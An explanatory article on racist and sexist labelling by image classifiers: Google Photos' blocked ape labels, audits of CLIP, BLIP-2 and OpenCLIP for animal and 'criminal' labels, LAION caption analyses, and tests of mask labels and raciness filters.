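On the first day, Zunger said the app should no longer make groups with the label, but searches could still return pictures where the software had failed to find a face. Google then disabled the category, "temporarily" according to Techlicious. Zunger also promised longer-term work on "better recognition of dark-skinned faces" (BBC, *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*).

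The block was still in place more than two years later. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED journalists searched a collection of 40,000 pictures that included many animals. Google confirmed to them that it had blocked "gorilla" after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In 2023, The New York Times ran a similar test on Google's and other companies' apps, using 44 pictures.

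| Search term | Google Photos, 2018 | Google Photos, 2023 | Apple Photos, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing | Only pictures containing the written word |
| Chimpanzee, monkey | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon, orangutan | Found | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found | Found |

Google had evidently extended the block. A spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, but its app recognised other animals well, so a deliberate block is the most likely explanation for its failed searches. A failed search alone doesn't prove that a company has blocked a word; Microsoft's OneDrive, for example, found no animals at all. Amazon Photos returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla".

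Google and Apple have since changed their photo search. Apple Photos has accepted descriptions in ordinary language since iOS 18, according to MacRumors, and Google uses its Gemini models to answer complex questions about a user's pictures. Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that users complained the new search struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. They also complained about other simple searches, so the cause may be poor search quality rather than a block.

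Google still seems to block some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" and "weed" failed with and without Gemini, while "hemp" found the pictures. This is one person's report, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 test of ape names on the new versions of either app.

### "Primates", "Animal" and "Mammal"

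Facebook made a similar mistake with a video that the Daily Mail had uploaded in June 2020. The video showed an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men celebrating a birthday. Facebook's software showed viewers a prompt to see more "videos about primates". According to Boise State Public Radio's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), the company apologised for an "unacceptable error" more than a year after the upload and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature.

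Kayser-Bril reports that a Berlin lawyer found an iPhone 8 had sorted some pictures depicting Black people under "Animal". AlgorithmWatch compared one of these pictures, which showed cartoon characters, with a slightly altered version. The phone labelled both versions "People", but it added "Animal" only to the one with darker skin. Google's Cloud Vision service likewise returned "Mammal" only for the darker version. When AlgorithmWatch put a dark overlay on other cartoon characters, Google's service labelled most of them as animals instead of humans.

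In the thermometer test, AlgorithmWatch had edited the lighter version of the picture. This time it put the overlay on the darker one, so traces of editing can't easily explain both results. But AlgorithmWatch doesn't report in the article how many characters it tried, and results for drawings may differ from those for photographs. The iPhone also made such mistakes with white people. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's reported that it had labelled her children "Animal".

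"Primate" and "mammal" are biologically correct labels for every human, but they cause harm when software applies them to Black people and not to others. Blocking the names of apes wouldn't have prevented any of these three labels.

### What a blocked label leaves in the model

A developer can block a label by hiding it from the results or by removing it before the softmax step. If the developer removes label $b$, the scores of the remaining labels rise in proportion:

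$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_b}$$

Here are invented scores for a picture of a person at a concert.

| Label | No block | "Gorilla" removed | "Gorilla" and "chimpanzee" removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gorilla | 50% | – | – |
| Chimpanzee | 30% | 60% | – |
| Person | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| Concert | 5% | 10% | 25% |

Removing only "gorilla" would replace one insult with another, which may be why Google extended its list. With both words gone, the classifier returns "person" at 75%. The feature vector is the same and the network is no better at telling people from apes, even though its answer now looks confident and correct.

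The old error can therefore resurface in any feature that uses the same vectors without the block. The New York Times tested Google Lens, which searches the web with a photograph, and found that it wouldn't name a gorilla but did show pictures of other gorillas, so the model behind it could evidently recognise the animal. The newspaper doesn't report checking whether photographs of Black people brought up pictures of apes, which would show whether the model still confused the two.

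Blocking a word also doesn't help when software acts on a label without displaying it. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at the company. A camera that makes this mistake could fail to report a visitor. Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product.

Zunger had mentioned a narrower option, being careful with certain words in photos of people. The app could hide ape labels only when it detects a person, so zoo pictures would stay searchable. But this fails when the software misses the person, as it had in the pictures Zunger said could still turn up. Suppose one in 100,000 pictures of people gets an ape label, and the detector misses the person in a tenth of those. The app would still show an ape label on 1,000 of every billion pictures of people.

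Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Users rarely need to search for gorillas, and a single mistake can hurt a great many people. That is a good argument for a temporary block in a photo app, but a weaker one for a block that lasted at least eight years, during which Google said it had improved the technology but gave users no way to check.

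### Which labels count as harmful

"Gorilla" is an ordinary word, so a filter for offensive labels would leave it in. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, therefore defined harm by the combination of label and picture. They drew up a list of ImageNet labels that count as harmful when a classifier applies them to a person:

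- monkeys, apes and lemurs, under names such as "gorilla", "baboon" and "great ape"
- "swine", "slug", "snake", "rat" and the general word "animal"
- "dog", but only for cropped faces, since people in everyday photographs often hold pets
- "prison", as a label that suggests crime

An image counts as harmfully labelled if any of its top five labels is on the list and has a score that reaches a threshold (10% for the main results). Goyal and colleagues argue for a threshold because a developer can discard a harmful label with a score of 2%, but one with a high score would reach the user.

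They tested several types of model on two image collections. On about 3,000 cropped faces, models trained on unlabelled images made the fewest harmful mistakes. On everyday photographs, models trained on Instagram pictures tended to be among the worst regardless of the training method, so the content of the training pictures may have mattered more than the method there. The researchers warn that their test will become unreliable if developers optimise models for it.

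### The audit of CLIP and BLIP-2

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2024) adapted this approach to zero-shot classification. OpenAI had earlier used zero-shot classification to test CLIP for animal labels on FairFace portraits. The Meta paper tested three sizes of CLIP and related models, including BLIP-2, which had also been trained to write captions.

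The researchers' main test used Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The participants had consented to the use of their videos and stated their own age and gender. The data also include each person's apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers cropped 26,358 face images from the videos.

Each model compared the crops with ImageNet's 1,000 labels plus "people" and "face". Twenty labels counted as harmful: 18 kinds of monkey and ape, "pig" and "cockroach". A crop counted as harmfully labelled if at least three of its top five labels were on this list. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

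| | Lightest skin | Darkest skin | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average across models | 21.6% | 72.9% | 51.3 | 3.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.7% | 44.5% | 37.8 | 6.6 |

BLIP-2 does better than CLIP on standard benchmarks, but its disparity is more than twice as bad when measured as a ratio. Hazirbas and colleagues describe the disparity this way, but in percentage points BLIP-2's gap was smaller than the average, and it gave fewer harmful labels to both groups.

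The gaps by gender and age changed direction between models. One CLIP model had a rate of 57.5% for cisgender women and 27.5% for cisgender men, while BLIP-2's rates were 33.6% and 45.7%. CLIP also tended to give more harmful labels to older people, and BLIP-2 to younger ones. Every model had a higher rate for darker skin, so that gap is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model's training.

BLIP-2's rates by gender also show that its overall rate was much closer to the 44.5% for the darkest skin than to the 6.7% for the lightest. Either a large share of the participants had very dark skin, or the rate for medium skin tones was almost as high, but the rates for the two extremes alone don't show which.

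To take confidence into account, the researchers weighted each harmful result by the model's scores. For $N$ crops, the weighted rate is roughly:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\bar{p}_i$$

The term $h_i$ is 1 if crop $i$ counts as harmfully labelled and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average score of its top five labels. Unweighted rates did not consistently rise or fall with CLIP model size, but larger CLIP models were much more confident in their harmful labels. BLIP-2 was less confident than any of the CLIP models. Comparing confidence between models is risky because softmax scores depend on how widely a model's similarities are spread.

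Face masks greatly reduced the rate of harmful labels in every model, and glasses, beards and moustaches reduced it too. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on features such as the mouth and nose. A simpler explanation for masks and glasses is that ImageNet has labels for sunglasses and several kinds of mask, so the model has more suitable labels to put in the top five when a face is covered.

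### Two suitable labels and five places

Few of ImageNet's labels fit a cropped face. A model that ranks "people" first and "face" second must still fill three more places. If "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "baboon" come next, the top-five rule counts the crop as harmfully labelled, although an app that displays only the top label would correctly show "people". The researchers also charted results for the top label alone, but the percentages above use the top-five rule.

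The list of labels makes such results more likely. If a face is slightly similar to "gorilla", it will probably also be similar to "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", so one resemblance can produce three harmful labels. Monkeys and apes also have faces, unlike most of the objects in ImageNet. Five labels drawn at random would meet the rule only about once in 15,000 draws, so the high rates reflect what the models had learned. But they don't mean that a photo app would call 73% of dark-skinned people apes.

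A related test shows that the set-up may matter. *DINOv2* (2023) used 2,955 images from the first version of Casual Conversations to test a model trained on images without captions.

| | *DINOv2* | Hazirbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Trained on 619 labels | Zero-shot, with about 1,000 labels |
| Minimum score | 10% | None |
| Harmful labels needed | One of the top five | Three of the top five |
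| Animal-label rate | 0.0% in every group | 21.6% to 72.9% on average |

The model with the zero rates often labelled people of all skin tones as human. An earlier model in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) had rates of at most 0.2% in any group on a similar test. These models were trained differently from CLIP and tested with different labels and thresholds, so the comparison can't show which difference removed the animal labels. Running CLIP with a 10% threshold and more labels that describe a face would help identify the cause.

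Adding a suitable label doesn't guarantee that a model will choose it. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested CLIP-type models on 597 portraits with eight labels, including "human being". When the training data grew from 400 million to 2.32 billion samples, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5%, but the models' measured tendency to choose "human being" halved.

The shortage of suitable labels also can't explain the gap between skin tones by itself, because the same labels and rule applied to every crop. Something in the pictures of darker-skinned people brought their vectors closer to those for the names of monkeys and apes. The models may have learned this from racist captions on the web, or from having too few pictures of dark-skinned people with ordinary captions. They may also have reacted to dark colours in general, since gorillas and chimpanzees have dark fur.

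### Dim light and blurred faces

Poor picture quality is another possible cause. Google's *Image equity* describes blurry portraits as a consistent concern for people with darker skin, and a face crop from a dim video may show little detail. Hazirbas and colleagues address pose, resolution and lighting by showing sample frames of people whom a model had labelled harmfully in every video. The faces in these frames are recognisable, but the frames don't measure how much lighting contributed to the gap.

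The same part of the audit suggests that conditions that vary between videos, such as light, pose and sharpness, contributed to the harmful labels. Only 245 of 5,566 people, or 4.4%, got harmful labels in all of their videos. If the result depended only on the person, this share would be about as high as the share of harmfully labelled crops, which averaged 21.6% even for the lightest skin. For most of the people affected, the result must have changed from one video to the next, although their skin stayed the same.

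Researchers could test lighting directly with the first version of Casual Conversations, which Hazirbas and colleagues also used. According to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), it has about fifteen videos for each of 3,011 people, with a note of whether the light was low. A subset contains one dark and one bright video of each person where possible. With $p_{iv}$ as the probability of a harmful label for person $i$ in video $v$, a suitable model would be:

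$$\log\frac{p_{iv}}{1-p_{iv}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{skin}_i + \beta_2\,\text{dim}_{iv} + \beta_3\,(\text{skin}_i \times \text{dim}_{iv}) + u_i$$

Here $\text{skin}_i$ is higher for darker skin, $\text{dim}_{iv}$ is 1 for a video in low light and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ accounts for other differences between people. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the skin-tone gap in good light, and $\beta_3$ measures how much low light widens it. If $\beta_1$ were close to zero and $\beta_3$ large, the obvious remedy would be to train on more pictures of dark-skinned people in low light. If $\beta_1$ were large, low light couldn't account for the gap, and a learned association would be more likely.

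Nobody appears to have published this analysis, or a repeat of the 2024 audit on the vision-language models that have since replaced CLIP and BLIP-2.

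## OpenAI's audit of CLIP and the label "criminal"

Three years before Meta's audit, OpenAI tested whether CLIP gave people animal or crime-related labels. Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP gave the animal labels mainly to Black faces and the crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces. Later researchers reused the harmful labels with different faces, and in most of their tests Black men received the label "criminal" most often.

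### Twenty-one labels for one face

Agarwal and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, using 21 labels. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with a gender. Four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and the other three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The last column below adds the two published rates, which don't overlap because each face has only one top label.

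| FairFace category | Crime label | Animal label | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave the seven harmful labels, taken together, to Black and White faces at almost the same rate, but it gave the animal labels to Black faces much more often. The confidence interval for the animal-label rate is 12.6% to 16.4% for Black faces, and no other group's rate is above 7.6%. With roughly 1,400 portraits per group, the half-percentage-point difference in crime labels between White and Indian faces is too small to distinguish from chance.

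The one-label rule also affects the crime column. A face whose top label is "gorilla" can't count as "criminal", even if "criminal" came a close second. The animal labels may therefore have lowered the rate of crime labels for Black faces more than for anyone else. *DataComp* (2023) avoids this problem by testing newer models with the crime labels and the animal labels in separate runs. It reports that the models still misclassified a significant proportion of people as criminal.

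The high rate of crime labels for White faces may have occurred because the correct label matched those faces poorly. When OpenAI used CLIP to classify FairFace portraits by race, CLIP was right for 58.3% of the White faces and 91.3% of all the others. People who write captions probably seldom mention that someone is white, so "white man" may match a White man's portrait only loosely. A crime label would then need less similarity to the portrait to score higher. The published rates can't confirm this explanation, but the similarity scores used to calculate them could.

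Men received crime labels more often than women, at 16.5% against 9.8%.

### The effect of adding "child"

People under 20 had the worst results, with about 18% getting a crime label and 14% an animal label. The harmless labels all described men and women, so none fitted a child. Agarwal and colleagues then added the label "child" and reran the test. The table gives the share of faces that got any of the seven harmful labels.

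| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Children aged 3 to 9 had the highest rate in the table with the first list and the lowest with the second, so the choice of list would have determined whether an auditor reported a strong bias against children or the opposite.

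The example below shows how a single label can do this. It uses invented similarities between a portrait of an eight-year-old Indian boy and five labels, and gives the softmax scores at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100.

| Label | Similarity | Score without "child" | Score with "child" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious person | 0.224 | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Indian man | 0.220 | 29.3% | 9.3% |
| Thief | 0.214 | 16.1% | 5.1% |
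| Animal | 0.210 | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Child | 0.240 | – | 68.4% |

The first four similarities are the same in both runs, so adding "child" shrinks all the old scores in the same proportion. "Suspicious person" still scores higher than "Indian man", so the boy would get the old label again if someone removed "child" from the list. For a 45-year-old man with the same first four similarities, "child" might have a similarity of only 0.19. It would then get less than 2% of the total score and leave the top label unchanged.

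A new harmless label can only replace other labels as the top match, so the rate of harmful top labels could not have risen in the second run, and the main finding is how far it fell. For the same reason, a developer could improve an audit result by adding harmless labels that match almost any face, without changing the model.

In a product, by contrast, the business using the model writes the list of labels and may leave out one it needs. A shop that sorts camera pictures into "customer" and "shoplifter" has no label for an assistant taking goods off a shelf. Agarwal and colleagues argue that users of such models need to learn how to design label sets.

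OpenAI published the racial breakdown only for the label list without "child". If the White and Indian portraits included more children than the others, part of the high rate at which CLIP gave those groups crime-related labels would have come from the missing "child" label.

### The Chicago faces and a larger training set

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, by Abeba Birhane and others, kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels but replaced the fourteen harmless ones with "human being". It used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had consented, been paid and chosen their own race and gender from a fixed list. They all posed in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression against a white background, so clothes and lighting can't explain differences between groups.

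The models came from OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP. It had trained the same architecture on two public collections of captioned web images: LAION-400M, with 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en, with 2.32 billion. The model trained on the smaller collection gave "criminal" as the top label for 21.2% of the 104 Black women and 14.0% of the 93 Black men. With the model trained on the larger collection, those shares rose to 41.3% and 77.4%.

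The researchers suspected the captions, so they ran a hate-speech detector on 16 million of them. It flagged 0.298% as hateful in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one. LAION's developers had used a CLIP model to discard pictures that didn't match their captions. For the larger collection, they lowered the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28, which may have let in worse material.

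The increase amounts to 46 captions in 100,000, which seems small for such a large change in the labels. A detector of hateful wording would also miss a neutral caption such as "Police release photo of suspect", which may do more than a hateful caption to associate a kind of face with crime.

### Larger and smaller models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. Several of these are the same model saved at different points in training. Only three architectures had versions trained on both collections, and their results went in different directions. The table shows how often "criminal" was the top label for Black and Latino men.

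| Architecture | Parameters | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | Latino men, 400M | Latino men, 2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 99.5% | 79.6% | 98.1% | 51.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 89.0% | 49.5% | 84.1% | 38.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 12.4% | 77.4% | 1.9% | 71.2% |

(The 12.4% replaces the earlier paper's 14.0%, apparently because it averages two stages of training.)

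More data made the label "criminal" more common in the large model and less common in the two small ones. Mozilla Foundation's *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) presented the finding as a general rule that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but the results for the small models contradict it. The small models learned from the same additional captions, so a higher share of hateful captions can't by itself explain the rise in the large model.

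The rise in the large model also partly reflects a shift from one crime label to another. As the training data grew, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points, while the share labeled "suspicious person" fell by about as much. When the crime labels are counted together, as OpenAI did, the rate for Black men hardly changed. The shift still matters because "criminal" is the worse accusation, but the model trained on the smaller collection already gave most of these men a crime label.

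Birhane and colleagues report scores close to zero for all four animal labels in this test, whatever the model or collection. In the same paragraph, however, they say that the models did put people in those categories.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared the same two collections using FairFace portraits. They calculated how far apart the crime-label rates of two racial groups were, relative to the lower rate, and averaged this over all pairs of groups:

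$$S_{A,B} = \frac{p_A - p_B}{p_B} \qquad (p_A > p_B)$$

With the larger collection, the average rose from 2.76 to 4.02 for ViT-L/14 and fell from 1.64 to 1.30 for ViT-B/32, the same directions as in the Chicago test. ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to only 3% of the faces with either collection, so its labels became less evenly distributed but no more common. At such low rates, a few portraits can change the measure a lot. If one group has a rate of 5% and another 1%, the result is 4, and 1% of a FairFace group is only about 16 portraits.

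A second set of 4,934 pictures showed people in settings such as offices and sports grounds. On these pictures, more data increased the racial gap for both models, although it had reduced the small model's gap on the first set.

For the crime labels, the LAION models had a smaller racial gap than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons with the same model size and 400 million image-text pairs. This conflicts with the conclusion of Al Sahili and colleagues that the source of the training data matters most and that LAION's data produces larger racial gaps than OpenAI's.

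They also tried to correct the models without retraining them. One method removes the directions associated with race and gender from the labels' vectors. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it reduced the racial gap in crime labels from 5.28 to 0.98, which an auditor looking only at the gap would have counted as a success. But the share of all faces given a crime label rose from 13% to 30%.

### Why the two audits rank groups differently

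White faces had the highest rate of crime labels in OpenAI's audit, and Latino faces ranked fifth of seven. In the Chicago test of the large model with the larger collection, Black men had the highest rate, followed by Latino men and then White men at 61.3%. Asian faces had the lowest rates in both audits. The two audits were set up differently in almost every respect.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
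|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10,000 portraits from Flickr, all ages | 597 volunteers in identical T-shirts |
| Harmless labels | 14 combinations of race and gender | "Human being" |
| What counts | Any of three crime labels | "Criminal" alone |
| Model | OpenAI's CLIP | Open models trained on LAION data |

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* also tested OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 on the Chicago faces. The model labelled only 13.4% of them "human being" and gave the other 87% a harmful label. In OpenAI's audit, the same kind of model had given harmful labels to about a fifth of the FairFace portraits. The LAION data had no part in either result, so the difference must come from the faces or the labels.

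The harmless labels are the more likely cause. Hardly anyone captions a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the phrase is probably a poor match for any face. Labels like "Black woman" or "Latino man" match the faces they describe much better, and in OpenAI's test they could score higher than "criminal". If "white man" matched White faces only weakly, it would have scored higher than "criminal" less often. Removing the fourteen labels would then increase the rate of crime-related labels more for the other groups than for White people, which could reverse the ranking without any change in the model.

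The Chicago portraits may also resemble police photographs, with their plain background, direct gaze and unsmiling faces. That could explain why so many White men also got the label "criminal", but it doesn't easily explain the gaps between groups, since everyone posed the same way. In preliminary checks, the researchers found that the "criminal" scores correlated with face width and prominent cheekbones. They warn of a return to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

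Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, another wording or another model could easily reverse their results. They argue that they followed the standard instructions at every step and still got harmful labels. That is a fair point about how easily such labels appear, but it doesn't support a ranking of groups. To rank them, someone would have to run both label sets on both collections of faces with the same model. This would take little computing time, since Al Sahili and colleagues ran their whole set of tests in less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

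### Crime words in 400 million captions

To look for the source of such associations, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the smaller collection. Some pictures had disappeared from the web, leaving 90.7% of the collection. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

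Three vision-language models then labelled samples of these boxes by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity. To find enough people from each group, the researchers searched the captions for names of countries and related words. With few exceptions, they kept only the boxes on which all three models agreed, and used them to train two smaller classifiers, which labelled everyone else. The classifiers could also use the label "unclear", and did so for the race of more than half the people.

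Two human annotators checked 648 pictures. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a person, though the two annotators often disagreed with each other about the same face.

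Girrbach and colleagues next collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. For each group $g$, they compared its share of these pictures with its share of the whole collection:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among pictures with crime words}}{\text{share of } g \text{ among all pictures}} - 1$$

A value of +100% means that the group appears with crime words twice as often as expected from its overall share. The value for men was +57%. The table shows the results for race alongside the crime labels from OpenAI's audit.

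| Group | Change with crime words in LAION-400M | Crime labels in OpenAI's audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 19.7% |
| Black | +51% | 16.4% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 4.4% |
| Latino | +19% | 10.8% |
| South Asian (Indian in FairFace) | +13% | 24.4% |
| White | −22% | 24.9% |
| East Asian | −22% | 1.3% |

Girrbach and colleagues write that their figures confirm the earlier findings. The figures do match for men and for the low rate among East Asian people, but not for White people, who appear with crime words less often than expected even though CLIP gave them the most crime labels. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own unpublished collection, so the captions in LAION-400M can't establish where CLIP's labels came from. The captions are better evidence about the OpenCLIP models.

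A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime series rather than a criminal. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between these roles, since it only brings the picture's vector closer to the whole caption's vector.

The figure for Middle Eastern people needs more caution than the others because they make up a small part of the collection, and human annotators often disagreed on whether someone looked Middle Eastern, Latino or White. If the classifier took a uniform or a ruined street as a sign that someone was Middle Eastern, the figure would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words.

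A change in who appears in the pictures probably doesn't explain what happened when the data grew. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed about 80,000 faces from the larger LAION collections, using the cleaned version that LAION re-released in 2024. Its classifiers put the White share at 50–60%. In LAION-400M, White people are about 28% of all the boxes, or somewhat over half of those with a clear label. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them would reveal only a large shift. *Unmasking LAION-5B* also found that angry faces were disproportionately male, but it didn't examine crime words.

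### A fit that predicts gender bias, not racial bias

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the captions predict a model's gender associations, using words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and a second list of more general words. For each word $c$, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women, $x(c)$. If 150 of 1,000 such pictures for "sailor" showed women, $x$ would be 0.15. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

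For the model's side, they calculated how much closer the word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, much as Steed and Caliskan had done for faces and weapons. This gives a value $d(c)$ for each word. They then drew the best straight line through the points and calculated how much of the variation it accounts for:

$$\hat d(c) = a + b\,x(c), \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c \bigl(d(c)-\hat d(c)\bigr)^2}{\sum_c \bigl(d(c)-\bar d\bigr)^2}$$

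Here $\bar d$ is the average of $d$ over all the words. $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71 for the list of social roles and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. It was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on similar data, it was 0.63 and 0.64. The statement that the captions predict 60–70% of gender bias is based on these values.

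The percentage describes differences between words. A model that doubled every association in its training data would still fit a straight line perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, so the result doesn't rule out that the models strengthened the bias in the captions. The captions are a plausible cause of the models' bias, since the models learned from them, but the result doesn't prove that they caused it.

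The fit concerns gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race but call the results inconclusive, because too few pictures of people who aren't White had captions containing the words in question. The 60–70% therefore can't be applied to the Black and Latino men whom the OpenCLIP models labelled "criminal". To find out how much the captions contributed to those labels, researchers would have to train the same model on different versions of the data, for example with and without the crime-related captions, and repeat the Chicago test on each resulting model.

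## Face masks, traditional dress and religious symbols in image filters

Image classifiers can misread what people wear. In 2020, data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson found that Google's image-labelling service returned "duct tape" for more than a quarter of their pictures of women in face masks. Those were recognition errors, but nudity filters can also make errors of judgement, such as treating a bare chest as sexual in a picture from a culture where it isn't.

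### Masks labelled "duct tape" and "fashion accessory"

Ilinca Barsan, the agency's director of data science, tested services from Google, IBM and Microsoft on 265 pictures of men in masks and 265 of women in masks. The pictures ranged from stock photographs to phone selfies, and the masks from home-made cotton to N95 respirators. The percentages below come from Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias*. The last column is calculated from them and assumes that every picture shows a different person.

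| Service and label | Women | Men | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, "duct tape" | 28% | 15% | 13 (6 to 20) |
| Microsoft, fashion accessory | 40% | 13% | 27 (20 to 34) |
| IBM, mask (correct) | 5% | 12% | 7 (2 to 12) |

Google's service also returned facial hair for 27% of the men, and Microsoft's returned a beard for 12% of the men and lipstick for 14% of the women. IBM's returned a gag for 23% of the women and "restraint or chains" for another 23%. Prothom Alo doesn't report how often IBM's service returned these two labels for men, so the results don't establish a gender gap. Masks made animal labels less common in Meta's audit, but in this test they led to other degrading labels.

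The gaps in the table are too large to be chance. Biometric Update's *Masks mistaken for duct tape, researchers experiment to reduce human bias* reports that Barsan concluded all three services showed gender bias. The cause of the gaps is less clear. *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* (Wiggers, 2020) reports Barsan's theory that Google's training pictures included sexist portrayals of women, perhaps as victims of violence. For the men, Barsan suggested that the service had learned from thousands of pictures of beards. Both ideas are plausible, but Barsan had no access to the training pictures.

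The men and women in the test also wore different masks. If more of the women wore patterned cloth, the fabric rather than the wearer's gender could have led to the label "fashion accessory". Some of the men may have had real beards showing around the mask, in which case "facial hair" was correct. Photographing each volunteer in the same three or four masks, against the same wall, would control for the fabric, and recording who has a beard would account for correct "facial hair" labels.

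### How a filter scores "raciness"

Nudity filters typically answer a narrower question than a general classifier does. To build one, a developer asks people to mark thousands of pictures as acceptable, sexually suggestive ("racy") or explicit, and trains a classifier to predict their answers. For a single yes-or-no label, the usual last step turns the raw number $z$ into a score with the logistic function:

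$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The racy score doesn't compete with other labels, so it avoids the shortage of suitable labels that distorted the CLIP audits. But it estimates how likely the raters would have been to call the picture racy. If most of them thought any bare female chest was sexual, the classifier will learn that view as well as how to detect a chest.

The platform then decides what to do with each score. It can remove a picture that scores above a high threshold, send one with a middling score to a human reviewer, or show a picture to fewer people. The Story Exchange's *New investigation reveals AI tools are sexualizing women's bodies in photos* explains that this last option, known as shadowbanning, happens without the user's knowledge. People rarely appeal a restriction they don't know about, so the platform gets few complaints that could reveal its mistakes.

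For a 2023 Guardian investigation, the data scientist Gianluca Mauro and the journalist Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of pictures of men and women through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that score how suggestive an image is. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the tools rated women in everyday situations as more suggestive than men, especially in pictures showing nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. For two pictures of people in underwear, Microsoft's tool gave the women a score of 96% and the men 14%.

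Mauro was also a test subject. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm* reports that Microsoft's tool gave a selfie of him, shirtless in long trousers, a raciness score of 22%. The score rose to 97% when he added a bra. If the tool uses the logistic function, $z$ rose from about −1.3 to 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "racy" by roughly 115.

The bra covered some of Mauro's skin, so the tool can't have been measuring only how much skin was bare. Bras may have appeared mostly in training pictures that raters had marked as racy, or the bra may have made the tool treat Mauro's body as a woman's. A sports vest and a plain strip of cloth would have been useful controls. GIJN writes that a 97% score would lead to severe suppression of the picture, but whether that happens depends on which platforms use the tool and where they set the threshold.

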